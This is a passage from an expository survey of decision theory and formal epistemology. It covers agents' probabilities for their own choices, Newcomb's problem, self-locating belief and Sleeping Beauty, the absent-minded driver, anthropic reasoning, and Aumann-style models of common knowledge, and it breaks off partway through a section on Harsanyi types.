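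Alan Hájek argues that if people had no probabilities for their own choices while deliberating, this would cause problems elsewhere. His *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) replies to the main arguments for the thesis, and *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes many of his objections. Suppose a person gives herself an even chance of choosing red wine tonight. If that probability vanishes when she starts to deliberate and reappears when she finishes, it has changed twice without any conditioning. Probabilities for events that depend on the choice would vanish too. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can have no probability that she will worry. He also finds it strange that onlookers may predict his choice while he may not, since he usually has better evidence than they do.

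Liu and Price answer that gaps like these are common in anyone who takes time to think. Their example is Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, and there is no other figure yet. This is a good answer for real people, but it doesn't help with the idealized agents of Savage's theory, who take no time to update. Liu and Price regard such gaps as a practical matter that faster thinking could remove.

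Liu and Price base their main defense on what philosophers call *transparency*. A person who is asked whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, when asked what she is about to do, she normally answers by deciding. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast owner asking a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. From the guest's point of view, the second question just repeats the first. He can know what he will do by making up his mind, rather than by studying his past choices.

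This makes the thesis much narrower. A person can have a probability for her own act that comes from a tentative decision, and someone else can predict her act from the evidence. But according to Liu and Price, she can't form an evidence-based prediction of her act while she is deciding whether to perform it. Even this may be too strong if we count a stored opinion as a probability. A guest who has said every day for a week that he would order toast, and never ordered it, still has that evidence about himself when he picks up the menu. Liu and Price accept that such a record could survive and that people could call it a probability, but they think deliberation takes away its usual role.

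James Joyce is usually counted among the opponents of the thesis. In his model of deliberation, a person's half-formed intention is a kind of belief about what she will do, which she revises step by step until she decides. But Liu and Price quote him as saying that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always fallacious, and Levi would agree. So the main dispute is over whether these probabilities exist, and neither side thinks the walker should leave her umbrella because she is likely to leave it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a different limit. If an agent chooses freely, even an outside predictor with full information about her and her situation can't always predict her act, and this holds even if she doesn't choose at random.

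### Acts as propositions

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that includes the choice from the start. States, acts and consequences are all *propositions*, things that can be true or false, and a person has probabilities and utilities for propositions of every kind. "I leave the umbrella" has a probability, and so does "it rains". Jeffrey calls the utility of a proposition its *desirability*. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

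U(X or Y) = [P(X) U(X) + P(Y) U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of "X or Y" is thus an average of the two separate desirabilities, weighted by probability. Suppose the walker gives herself a 0.8 probability of leaving the umbrella and thinks that her choice has no connection with the weather. Leaving it in rain has a probability of 0.24 and a desirability of 0, and leaving it in dry weather has a probability of 0.56 and a desirability of 10. The desirability of leaving it is 5.6 / 0.8 = 7, as in Savage's theory. The 0.8 cancels out, and it would cancel whatever its value. The general formula for an act A is

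U(A) = P(S₁ | A) U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) U(A and S₂) + … ,

with a term for each state S. Given the conditional probabilities, her probability of performing A makes no difference to its desirability. It does affect the desirability of "I go for a walk", which is true whichever way she chooses. With the 0.8 this comes to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. Spohn rejects Jeffrey's theory because it includes probabilities for acts, and he notes that if we removed them, we could no longer assign desirabilities to such combinations of acts.

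The diagonal argument does not apply here. In Spohn's formal version of the theory, the acts are the cells of a partition of the state space. Each cell contains at least one state, so the acts cannot outnumber the states. The theory requires only that a person who can consider two propositions can also consider "X and Y", "X or Y" and "not X". She doesn't have to rank an act that soaks her in exactly those states where she takes the umbrella. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favors the theory partly for this reason and partly because it lets a person include propositions about her own future beliefs.

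This leaves Jeffrey and Bolker with a weaker result about measurement. Savage's axioms determine a single set of probabilities. In the discussion below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a co-author of the post explains that Bolker's theorem can leave several sets that fit the same preferences without a further condition, such as unbounded utilities or direct judgments about which propositions are more probable.

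Acts with a probability of zero cause a more serious difficulty. The conditional probability of rain given that she takes the umbrella is the probability of both divided by the probability that she takes it. If she becomes certain that she will leave it, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory doesn't rank propositions of zero probability, so taking the umbrella no longer has any desirability. She can't say that leaving it is better, although this may be why she is certain to leave it. Artificial agents that can prove facts about their own choices face a version of this difficulty, known as the five-and-ten problem.

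One remedy is Levi's weak thesis, that the agent cannot become certain of what she will do while she is still choosing. Another is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that she can have a probability of rain given an act even if the act has probability zero or no probability. Rabinowicz thinks that evidential theories could take this form. Spohn prefers a model of Fishburn's that gives each act its own probability distribution over consequences and gives the acts no probabilities. But it is very hard to derive so many distributions from preferences alone, and Spohn considers it much harder than deriving one.

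### Newcomb's problem

The walker's act gave her no evidence about the weather, so Savage's formula and Jeffrey's gave the same answer. The formulas can give different answers when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Whichever she does, she thinks there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it.

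| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

By Jeffrey's formula, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. *Evidential decision theory*, the rule of choosing the act with the highest desirability, therefore recommends taking only the closed box. With these prizes, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

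*Causal decision theory* recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing she does now can change that. If q is her probability that the box is full, taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. *Decision and foreknowledge* states this theory using an *imaging function*, which gives the probability that one possible world would result if the person performed a certain act in another. Both acts lead from any world with a full box to worlds with a full box.

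Savage's theory gives the causal answer if the states are "full" and "empty". But suppose the states are "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Then taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000 again. These states meet the requirement that their probabilities be the same whatever she does, but her act still affects which of them is true. If the box is full, for example, the predictor is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Anyone applying the theory therefore has to decide first which kind of independence the states need. Savage himself had doubts on this point, and Spohn quotes him asking whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events".

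Defenders of the evidential answer point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Defenders of the causal answer reply that, given what is already in the boxes, anyone in either group gets $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one. Both claims are true, but the two sides disagree about whether a rational person should choose the act that would be the best news about what the boxes contain or the act that would do her the most good given what they contain.

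Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. As he describes it, the predictor's reliability is the probability of each choice given the prediction. To calculate the value of an act, we need the reverse, the probability of each prediction given the choice. Suppose that 99% of the people predicted to take one box do so, and 99% of those predicted to take both do so. If the predictor predicts that half of all people will take one box, a person who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding a million. If it predicts that only 1% will, her chance is just 50%, because it is wrong about as many one-boxers as it is right about. So calculating the reverse probabilities requires an overall probability for each prediction, which implies a probability for each choice. Levi holds that a person who is deliberating has no probabilities for her own choices.

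One could avoid the derivation by stating the probability of each prediction given each choice, as the first version of the problem did. But Rabinowicz warns that stating the probability of each choice given each prediction as well can fix the unconditional probabilities. If the 99% figure holds in both directions, solving two equations in two unknowns shows that the person must give herself exactly a 50% chance of taking one box. If only the probabilities of the predictions given the choices are stated, she can compare the acts without assigning a probability to her own choice, and the dispute between the two theories remains.

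### Conditioning and intervening

Pedro Ortega's *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* gives an example in which treating one's own act as evidence clearly goes wrong. Two urns look the same, but the left one holds one white ball and three black, and the right one holds three white and one black. An opponent either swaps them or leaves them in place, with equal probability. A player then picks an urn, and the opponent draws a ball from it. If the player can see whether the opponent swapped the urns, she picks the left urn with probability 3/4 when they are in place and 1/4 when they are swapped.

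Now suppose the opponent makes the swap in secret. The player has to average over the two cases, so she picks the left urn with a probability of 1/2, and suppose that she does pick it. If she conditions on her pick using the original probabilities, her probability that the opponent swapped the urns falls from 1/2 to

(1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/4.

This is absurd, because she has learned nothing about the urns. Ortega's remedy is an *intervention*, an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made central to the study of causes. She sets her pick to "left" whether or not the urns were swapped and leaves the probabilities of everything earlier unchanged, so her probability of a swap stays at 1/2. If the opponent then draws a black ball, she conditions on that as usual. Her probability of a swap falls to 1/4, because a black ball from the left urn is three times as likely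 if the urns were not swapped as if they were. Ortega concludes that a subject can never learn from its own actions, only from their effects.

If the person facing Newcomb's boxes intervenes on her choice in this way, her probability of a full box doesn't change, and she should take both. But the urns don't settle the dispute, because the player's mistake was to use probabilities from a game in which she could see the swap. In the secret game her pick has no connection with the swap, so conditioning with the correct probabilities also gives 1/2. Newcomb's predictor does tend to foresee what people choose, so correcting the probabilities doesn't remove the connection there.

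Ortega's rule also treats the choice as fully determined by what the subject already knows when she makes it. This may not hold for a person who knows her own character imperfectly. If she has always thought of herself as cautious and then finds that she has left her umbrella at home despite a black sky, she has learned something about herself but nothing about the rain.

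## Can a model say who and where the observer is?

When the walker finds that she has left her umbrella at home, she learns a fact that her neighbour could learn just as well by looking. But even if she had a complete description of the world, covering everyone in it and every moment of their lives, she might not know which person she is or which moment is now.

### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief, "I am making a mess", made him stop and straighten the sack.

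Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry argues that no description can replace "I" in his new belief, "I am making a mess". Believing "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A longer description has the same problem, and it may also be wrong. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store. He would still be right that he was making a mess, even though the description did not fit him.

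*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis 1979) gives a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. In Savage's terms, they know the true state, so they are not uncertain about any event, yet each could still learn which god he is.

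One may doubt that such gods are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) concedes that stories of this kind have to be strange, because ordinary people can nearly always pick themselves out by some description, and it puts more weight on everyday differences in behavior. When a bear attacks one of two hikers, both believe the bear is attacking the same man, but that man curls up while his friend runs for help. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object that such differences aren't peculiar to beliefs about oneself. A shopper who wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess may pass Superman several times before realizing they are the same man. Perhaps a good general theory of how people think of one thing in two ways would cover Perry's case too. Even without that theory, a decision table needs a column for each hiker if the best act depends on which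 hiker one is.

### Centred worlds

Lewis supplies the columns by replacing possible worlds with *centred worlds*, an idea he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine imagined a cat that is being chased by a dog and wants to be on a roof. In a world with two similar cats, one on a roof and one in a dog's jaws, the cat seems both to want and to fear that world. Marking one cat as the centre removes the conflict. In the usual version, a centred world consists of a world, a time and an individual who exists in that world at that time.

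The walker knows that Monday is wet and Tuesday is dry, but not which day it is. She now has two possibilities to weigh, which belong to the same world and differ only in the time at the centre. If she gives each a probability of 0.5, leaving the umbrella is worth 5 and taking it is worth 6, so she takes it. Lewis's example is an amnesiac lost in a library, either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or at Harvard, where it is up. He knows that each library contains a lost amnesiac. If both go down, one gets out and the other doesn't. Both results occur in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart, but it matters a great deal to him which one is his.

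Lewis thought that decision theory would need to change "very little" to accommodate all this. He was right about a single choice at a single moment, since the calculation is the same and only the possibilities it covers are new, but problems arise when time passes.

### When the date changes

Perry describes a professor who knows that his department meets at noon. At half past eleven the professor is certain that it is not yet noon, so he gives "it is now noon" a probability of 0. Conditioning can't raise a probability from 0, so if he relied on it alone, he would never come to believe that it was noon and would never leave for the meeting. Conditioning suits a hypothesis such as "the atomic number of lead is 82", which stays true or false while the evidence comes in. But "it is now noon" is false at half past eleven and true thirty minutes later, so the professor has to change its probability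 as time passes.

Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Namjoong Kim links beliefs about today to later beliefs about yesterday, so that Wednesday's probability for "it is raining today" becomes Thursday's probability for "it rained yesterday". Joseph Halpern and Christopher Meacham start from claims with fixed dates, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and derive the rest from those. Michael Titelbaum carries over only the claims that the person is certain have not changed in truth value.

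Kim's kind of rule has two steps, shifting and then conditioning. The figures that *Belief update* gives for the shift fit the walker. Suppose she fell asleep on Sunday and now thinks it 80% likely that she slept for 24 hours and 20% likely that she slept for 48. Shifting her certainty about Sunday forward gives Monday a probability of 0.8 and Tuesday 0.2, so leaving the umbrella is worth only 2. Then she hears a delivery van that comes every Tuesday but only one Monday in ten. Conditioning on this raises her probability of Tuesday to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 7.1, so she leaves it. The 0.8 came from her sense of how long she had slept, and she could not have reached it by conditioning on Sunday's opinions.

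### Sleeping Beauty

It is less clear how to shift when a person may go through the same situation twice. In a problem that the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the whole plan. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

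| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's answer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's answer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Elga points out that the researchers will wake Sleeping Beauty on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it that night. If she learns that it is Monday, she is considering a fair toss that has yet to happen, and she should give heads a probability of 1/2. Heads-and-Monday must therefore be as probable as tails-and-Monday. The two tails wakings feel the same to her, so they are equally probable too, and each of the three possible wakings has probability 1/3.

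In a 2001 reply, Lewis starts from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. He argues that she already knew she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. The two tails wakings get 1/4 each. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that when she learns it is Monday, conditioning raises her credence in heads to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet.

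Elga and Lewis both accept that the tails wakings are equally likely and that Beauty may condition on "it is Monday". They disagree about one premise, that her probability for heads can change only if she gets new evidence that bears on the coin, whether about the world or about her own place in it. Lewis accepts the premise and counts "it is Monday" as such evidence, but not merely waking. Elga rejects it and lets her probability for heads fall to 1/3 on waking, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect. Her probability for heads can't be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she hears that it is Monday, because tails-and-Monday would then also need 1/2, leaving zero for tails-and-Tuesday. Some philosophers keep 1/2 at both points, but they have to deny that she may condition on the date in the normal way.

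Long-run frequencies don't decide between 1/2 and 1/3, because heads comes up in half of the experiments and precedes a third of the wakings. Bets look more promising. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) considers a problem with the same structure as Beauty's, with a deal offered at every waking that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, the deal seems to be worth 5 cents, so she accepts it each time. But on tails she accepts it twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average. If she assigned heads a probability of 1/3, she would refuse the deal.

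Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude in *The Forgetful Passenger* that a forgetful person's probabilities may change without new information. In their example, a forgetful traveller can pay $30 for each ticket he is offered, and a winning ticket pays $100. Half of his possible trips offer one losing ticket, a quarter offer two losing tickets, and a quarter offer two winning tickets. Before he sets out, a ticket has a 1/4 chance of winning, so it is not worth $30. Yet buying every ticket earns him $5 per trip on average, because over many trips a third of the tickets he is offered are winners.

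A defender of 1/2 can reply that if Beauty is sure to choose alike at both tails wakings, accepting the $1.10 deal means accepting both losses, so she should count $2 against it. She then refuses the deal as well. But if she assigned a probability of 1/3 and also counted both losses, she would wrongly turn down a deal paying $3 on heads, which earns 50 cents per experiment on average. So the bets test a probability only in combination with a view about how much she is deciding each time she wakes.

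### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves the same question. Before setting out, a driver plans his route home along a highway with two exits. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore can't plan to act differently at the two exits, but he can plan to continue with some probability p at any exit he reaches.

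| Where he leaves the highway | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First exit (a disastrous area) | 0 | 1 − p |
| Second exit (home) | 4 | p(1 − p) |
| Neither (a motel) | 1 | p² |

His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Always continuing would give him 1 and always exiting 0, so he gains by leaving his choice partly to chance. Without this kind of forgetting, a random choice can never beat the best definite one.

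Now he reaches a junction. On that plan he comes to the first junction on every trip and the second on two-thirds of his trips, so the probability that he is at the first is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders p. If he is at the first junction, a new p will give him 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it will give him 4(1 − p) + p, which is 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases, he gets

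3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3. The driver has learned nothing that he didn't already expect when he was in the bar, and his tastes haven't changed, yet he seems to have a reason to drop the best plan he could make.

He would be wrong to follow it, because a driver who continues with probability p = 1/3 at every junction averages 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, the same as one who goes straight to the motel. The calculation is also inconsistent with its own result. With p = 1/3, his probability of being at the first junction would be 3/4, and the same reasoning would then give p = 1/2. The calculation returns the value of p it assumes only at p = 4/9, where the average is about 1.19.

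Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. The driver at a junction has different things to consider from the driver in the bar, but their decisions are compatible. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe the driver in this solution as controlling only what he does now and taking what he does at the other junction as given. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, which averages 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first junction, he has a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing therefore averages 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6. He has no reason to depart from the plan, and 2/3 is the only probability for which this is true.

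The agreement is slightly weak, because exiting for certain would look just as good to him at that moment. It also relies on treating the other junction as if someone else were driving, which Piccione and Rubinstein find natural in some cases but not in all. The driver can't tell the junctions apart, so any reason he has to exit at one is also a reason to exit at the other. But this doesn't support 1/3 either. The calculation that gives 1/3 applies his new p to the junction ahead, while its 3/5 still assumes that he used 2/3 at the junction behind. If his choice determines what he does at both junctions, it also determines how often he reaches the second, and his payoff is again 4p − 3p².

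Piccione and Rubinstein trace the difficulty to Savage's requirement that states not depend on acts. "I am at the second junction" can be true only if the driver continued at the first, so it can't serve as a state for a choice that covers both junctions. Holding his choice at the other junction fixed repairs this, because his location then depends on a choice he isn't now making. But the repair has limits. In the original example, the driver's information forms a partition in which he can't tell the two junctions apart. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption that information forms a partition and constructs a case in which the plan that is best beforehand is no longer best once the driver is on the road. In some of Board's cases, a driver with more information also does worse than one with less, contrary to Savage's theorem about free observations.

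### Data that need an observer

A scientist may know the date and her own name and still face a problem of self-location, because her data depend on where she collects them. The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a fish expert who casts a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Suppose the expert gives even odds to two hypotheses, that all fish are longer than two inches and that only half are. He then catches ten fish, all longer than two inches. If his net could hold fish of any size, this catch would have a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the second, and he could be almost sure that all fish are long. But short fish slip through the net, so he was certain to catch only long ones under either hypothesis, and his odds should stay even. Ordinary conditioning gives this answer as long as his likelihoods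 account for the mesh.

Some data can be collected only if an observer exists. Nobody can report that life failed to arise on her own planet, so a biologist who knows that it arose on Earth shouldn't treat Earth as a planet drawn at random from all planets. Here too, a careful likelihood may be enough, but it isn't in the following case from cosmology. Suppose that one theory puts the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a rival puts it at 3.1. If the universe is big enough, someone will almost certainly read 2.7 even if the rival theory is true, because some instruments will fail. The fact that someone reads 2.7 therefore favours neither theory, although any physicist would take her own reading of 2.7 as strong evidence for the first.

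The philosopher Nick Bostrom accounts for this with the *self-sampling assumption*, under which an observer should reason as if she were a random member of some *reference class* of observers. Nearly everyone in the class reads 2.7 on one theory and hardly anyone does on the other, so "I read 2.7" is evidence for the first theory after all.

The obvious difficulty is deciding whom to include in the class. Suppose a fair coin decides whether researchers create one human, on heads, or one human and nine chimpanzees, on tails. The human knows this and knows she isn't a chimpanzee. If the class contains only humans, she was certain to be human however the coin landed, so her probability for heads stays at 1/2. If the class also includes chimpanzees, she had only a 1 in 10 chance of being human if the coin landed tails, so her probability for heads rises to 10/11. The facts about the coin and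 the animals don't determine which class she should use.

The *doomsday argument* depends on the same choice. Roughly a hundred billion people have been born so far. Suppose we give a 1% chance to a short history with 200 billion people in all and a 99% chance to a long one with 200 trillion. If each of us is a random member of the human race, then being about the hundred-billionth person is a thousand times more likely in the short history, and the probability of that history rises from 1% to 91%. If the class left out people of the far future, the probability would stay at 1%.

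Bostrom accepts that the class is partly up to the reasoner, much as a prior is, but argues that some choices are bad. A class containing only observers with exactly her evidence is too narrow, because everyone in it reads 2.7 on both theories, and measuring the radiation would not help physicists choose between them. Others add a *self-indication assumption*, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. In the chimpanzee case, tails then gets ten times the weight if chimpanzees count. This exactly offsets the 1 in 10 chance, so the probability of heads is 1/2 whichever class she uses. The doomsday shift disappears in the same way. Applied to wakings, the assumption gives Beauty a probability of 1/3 for heads, while self-sampling alone gives her 1/2.

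This reply is neater, but it supports conclusions that are too strong. If two cosmologies fit the data equally well and one has a trillion times as many observers, the reply makes that one a trillion times more probable before anyone runs a test to distinguish them. In *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, Bostrom examines three models for reasoning about one's own location and finds paradoxical results in each.

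### A dot on the map

Lewis compares knowledge of the world to a map that lacks a dot marked "location of this map". The map can be accurate without the dot, which centring a world adds. The dot marks the walker's place but doesn't show how she got from Sunday to a 0.8 probability of Monday. Lewis's worlds are complete, so they already include whatever goes on in her head, and the dot adds nothing to it. The model still assigns her probabilities to the worlds from outside, as it did with rain and dry. Elga and Lewis could agree on every detail of Beauty's three centred worlds and still disagree about the probability of heads, because none of those worlds contains the rule for weighting the three.

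## Can the states describe what the observer knows?

Bob is deciding whether to ring his friend Ann, the walker, and warn her that it is raining. Both the weather and whether Ann already knows about it matter to his decision, so his states have to describe her knowledge too.

Robert Aumann's method in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) needs only partitions. He puts two people in one state space and gives each a partition of it. Suppose for now that the forecast is never wrong, and that Bob hears it every morning but Ann hears it only on some mornings.

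| State | Weather | Has Ann heard the forecast? | States Ann can't rule out | States Bob can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | yes | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | rain | no | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | dry | yes | 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | dry | no | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

A person knows an event if it contains every state she can't rule out. If P(ω) is Ann's cell at state ω, then

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) is contained in E}

is the set of states in which she knows E. Rain is the event {1, 2}. Bob knows that it is raining in both of those states, but Ann knows it only in state 1, because in state 2 she can't rule out state 4, where it is dry. "Ann knows that it is raining" is therefore the event {1}.

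"Ann knows that it is raining" is an event like any other, so we can ask whether Bob knows it. In state 1 he doesn't know it, because he can't rule out state 2. "Bob knows that Ann knows that it is raining" is not true in any state, and Bob can never be sure that his call is unnecessary. "Ann knows that Bob knows that it is raining" is true in state 1.

An event is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In Aumann's test, we start from the true state, move to any state that either person can't rule out there, and keep moving in the same way. The event is common knowledge if it contains every state we can reach. From state 1, Bob's cell leads to state 2, Ann's then leads to state 4, and Bob's then leads to state 3. So the rain isn't common knowledge even in state 1, where both know that it is raining.

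### Does Ann know how Bob finds things out?

In state 2 Ann has missed the forecast, yet the model implies that she knows Bob knows whether it is raining, because he knows this in all four states. Her knowledge comes from the partition we gave Bob, not from anything she learned from anyone. *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions* examines whether, in general, assuming that Ann knows that Bob knows something means we also have to assume that she knows how he gets his information.

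If Ann doubts that Bob always listens, we can split each state according to whether he listened. Bob's partition of the eight new states has three cells: two states in which he heard a forecast of rain, two in which he heard a forecast of dry weather, and four in which he heard nothing. Ann can now be unsure whether he knows the forecast. But the same question arises about the new partition, and would arise again after another split.

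Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, answers that the splitting stops once the states are complete. A complete description of a state covers how each person gets information there, and therefore which other states that person can't tell apart from it. If Ann were unsure which states Bob can't tell apart, the description would be incomplete. Aumann calls this a tautology and compares the descriptions to a code book. He adds that the question of whether people know each other's partitions has no formal content, because people in the model know events, and a partition isn't an event. The answer also doesn't affect what anyone does, since each person decides using only her own partition.

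This argument is nearly circular. A complete description of state 1 has to list the states that Bob can't tell apart from it, which are 1 and 2. So it mentions state 1 itself, and also state 2, whose own description mentions state 1 again. This is harmless if the numbers are only labels, but then any partition would pass the test, since we could write its cells into the descriptions. Passing would therefore show nothing about which partition Ann and Bob should take for granted. To avoid the circle, we would have to describe the states without mentioning partitions and then derive the partitions from the descriptions.

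Dov Samet did something like this by constructing states as sets of propositions, some of them about knowledge. Aumann took a similar approach in his 1989 lecture notes. We start with a basic sentence such as "it is raining" and form longer ones using "not", "and", "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that". A state is then a consistent set of sentences to which we can't add any other sentence without contradiction. No sentence mentions a state. Ann can't tell two states apart if they contain the same sentences beginning "Ann knows that". Aumann concluded that anyone who understands these sentences knows the partitions.

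Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, agrees that anyone who understands the sentences knows what "Ann knows" means, but he shows that the sentences don't determine the partitions. In his example, each state consists of one basic fact, say whether it is raining, and an infinite string of 0s and 1s for each person. Ann's first digit is 1 if she knows whether it is raining, and 0 if she doesn't. Her second digit is 1 if she knows Bob's first digit, her third is 1 if she knows his second, and so on. Bob's digits work the same way. Heifetz sets up the strings so that there are always infinitely many of Bob's digits that Ann doesn't know.

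Now suppose she also learns whether those unknown digits are all the same from some point on. She can rule out more states than before, so her partition has changed. But every sentence keeps its truth value, because a sentence contains "knows" only finitely many times. Its truth therefore depends on finitely many digits, which can't settle how an infinite string continues. The sentences fit Ann equally well with or without the extra information. Heifetz finds that as many pairs of partitions fit the sentences as there are sets of real numbers. He concludes that taking one pair to be common knowledge is a real assumption, made outside the formal model. His result makes no difference to Bob's phone call, but it refutes Aumann's claim that the sentences determine the partitions.

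### A state that fixes what everyone does

In his 1987 paper, Aumann also includes each player's act in the states, which he can do because each player has a fixed list of acts. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
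|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each cell except the crash, and a mediator draws one and privately tells each driver what to do. If the mediator tells Ann to swerve, she thinks Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Swerving is then worth 4 to her and driving on 3.5, so she swerves. If the mediator tells her to drive on, she knows Bob will swerve, so she gets 7 by driving on instead of 6 by swerving. Bob's position is the same, so neither has a reason to disobey.

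Aumann calls a pattern of play like this a *correlated equilibrium*. He proves that if the players share a prior and each maximizes expected payoff in every state, their acts must form one. Here each driver averages 5. If they randomized independently, each would average 4⅔ in the only equilibrium where both randomize.

Aumann answers the objection that Ann has no choice if the state fixes her act. He replies that the model describes the game as seen by an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose. This observer assigns a probability of 2/3 to Ann swerving. Ann also has to look at the game from the outside, because she needs to work out what Bob expects, and he doesn't know what the mediator told her. But she doesn't need the 2/3 to decide what to do. Spohn and Levi object to assigning probabilities to one's own acts during deliberation, but they could accept the number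 as someone else's forecast.

Ann's act also seems to be evidence about Bob's, since he is certain to swerve when she drives on and only 50% likely to swerve when she does. Aumann says that she is really conditioning on the information that led her to choose the act, here the mediator's message. This is a good answer when there is such a message.

The states leave out one part of Ann's reasoning. She swerves partly because driving on might cause a crash, but no state contains a crash. The states record only what each driver does and knows, so the analyst has to supply what would have happened otherwise. The 3.5 comes from the payoff table, on the assumption that Bob would do the same thing whatever Ann did.

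### Beliefs about beliefs

Partitions describe what people know, but Bob may also want to know how likely Ann thinks rain is. Aumann later included each player's probabilities in the description of each state. John Harsanyi had already built models of this kind in 1967 and 1968, for games whose players are unsure of each other's information. He gave each player a *type*, a complete description of her beliefs, including her beliefs about the other players' beliefs.

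We can build Ann's type one level at a time. We return to the walker's original forecaster, who is sometimes wrong. Bob always hears the forecast. Ann missed it this morning, but Bob thinks there is an even chance that she heard it.

Ann's first level is her probability of rain, 0.3. Her second level is a joint distribution over the weather and Bob's first level. Bob's first level is 0.77 if he heard a forecast of rain and 0.09 if he heard one of dry weather.

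| | Bob's probability of rain is 0.77 | Bob's probability of rain is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Dry | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The numbers are the same as in the original forecast table, but the forecasts are now Bob's opinions. The top row adds up to 0.3, which is necessary for her second level to agree with her first.

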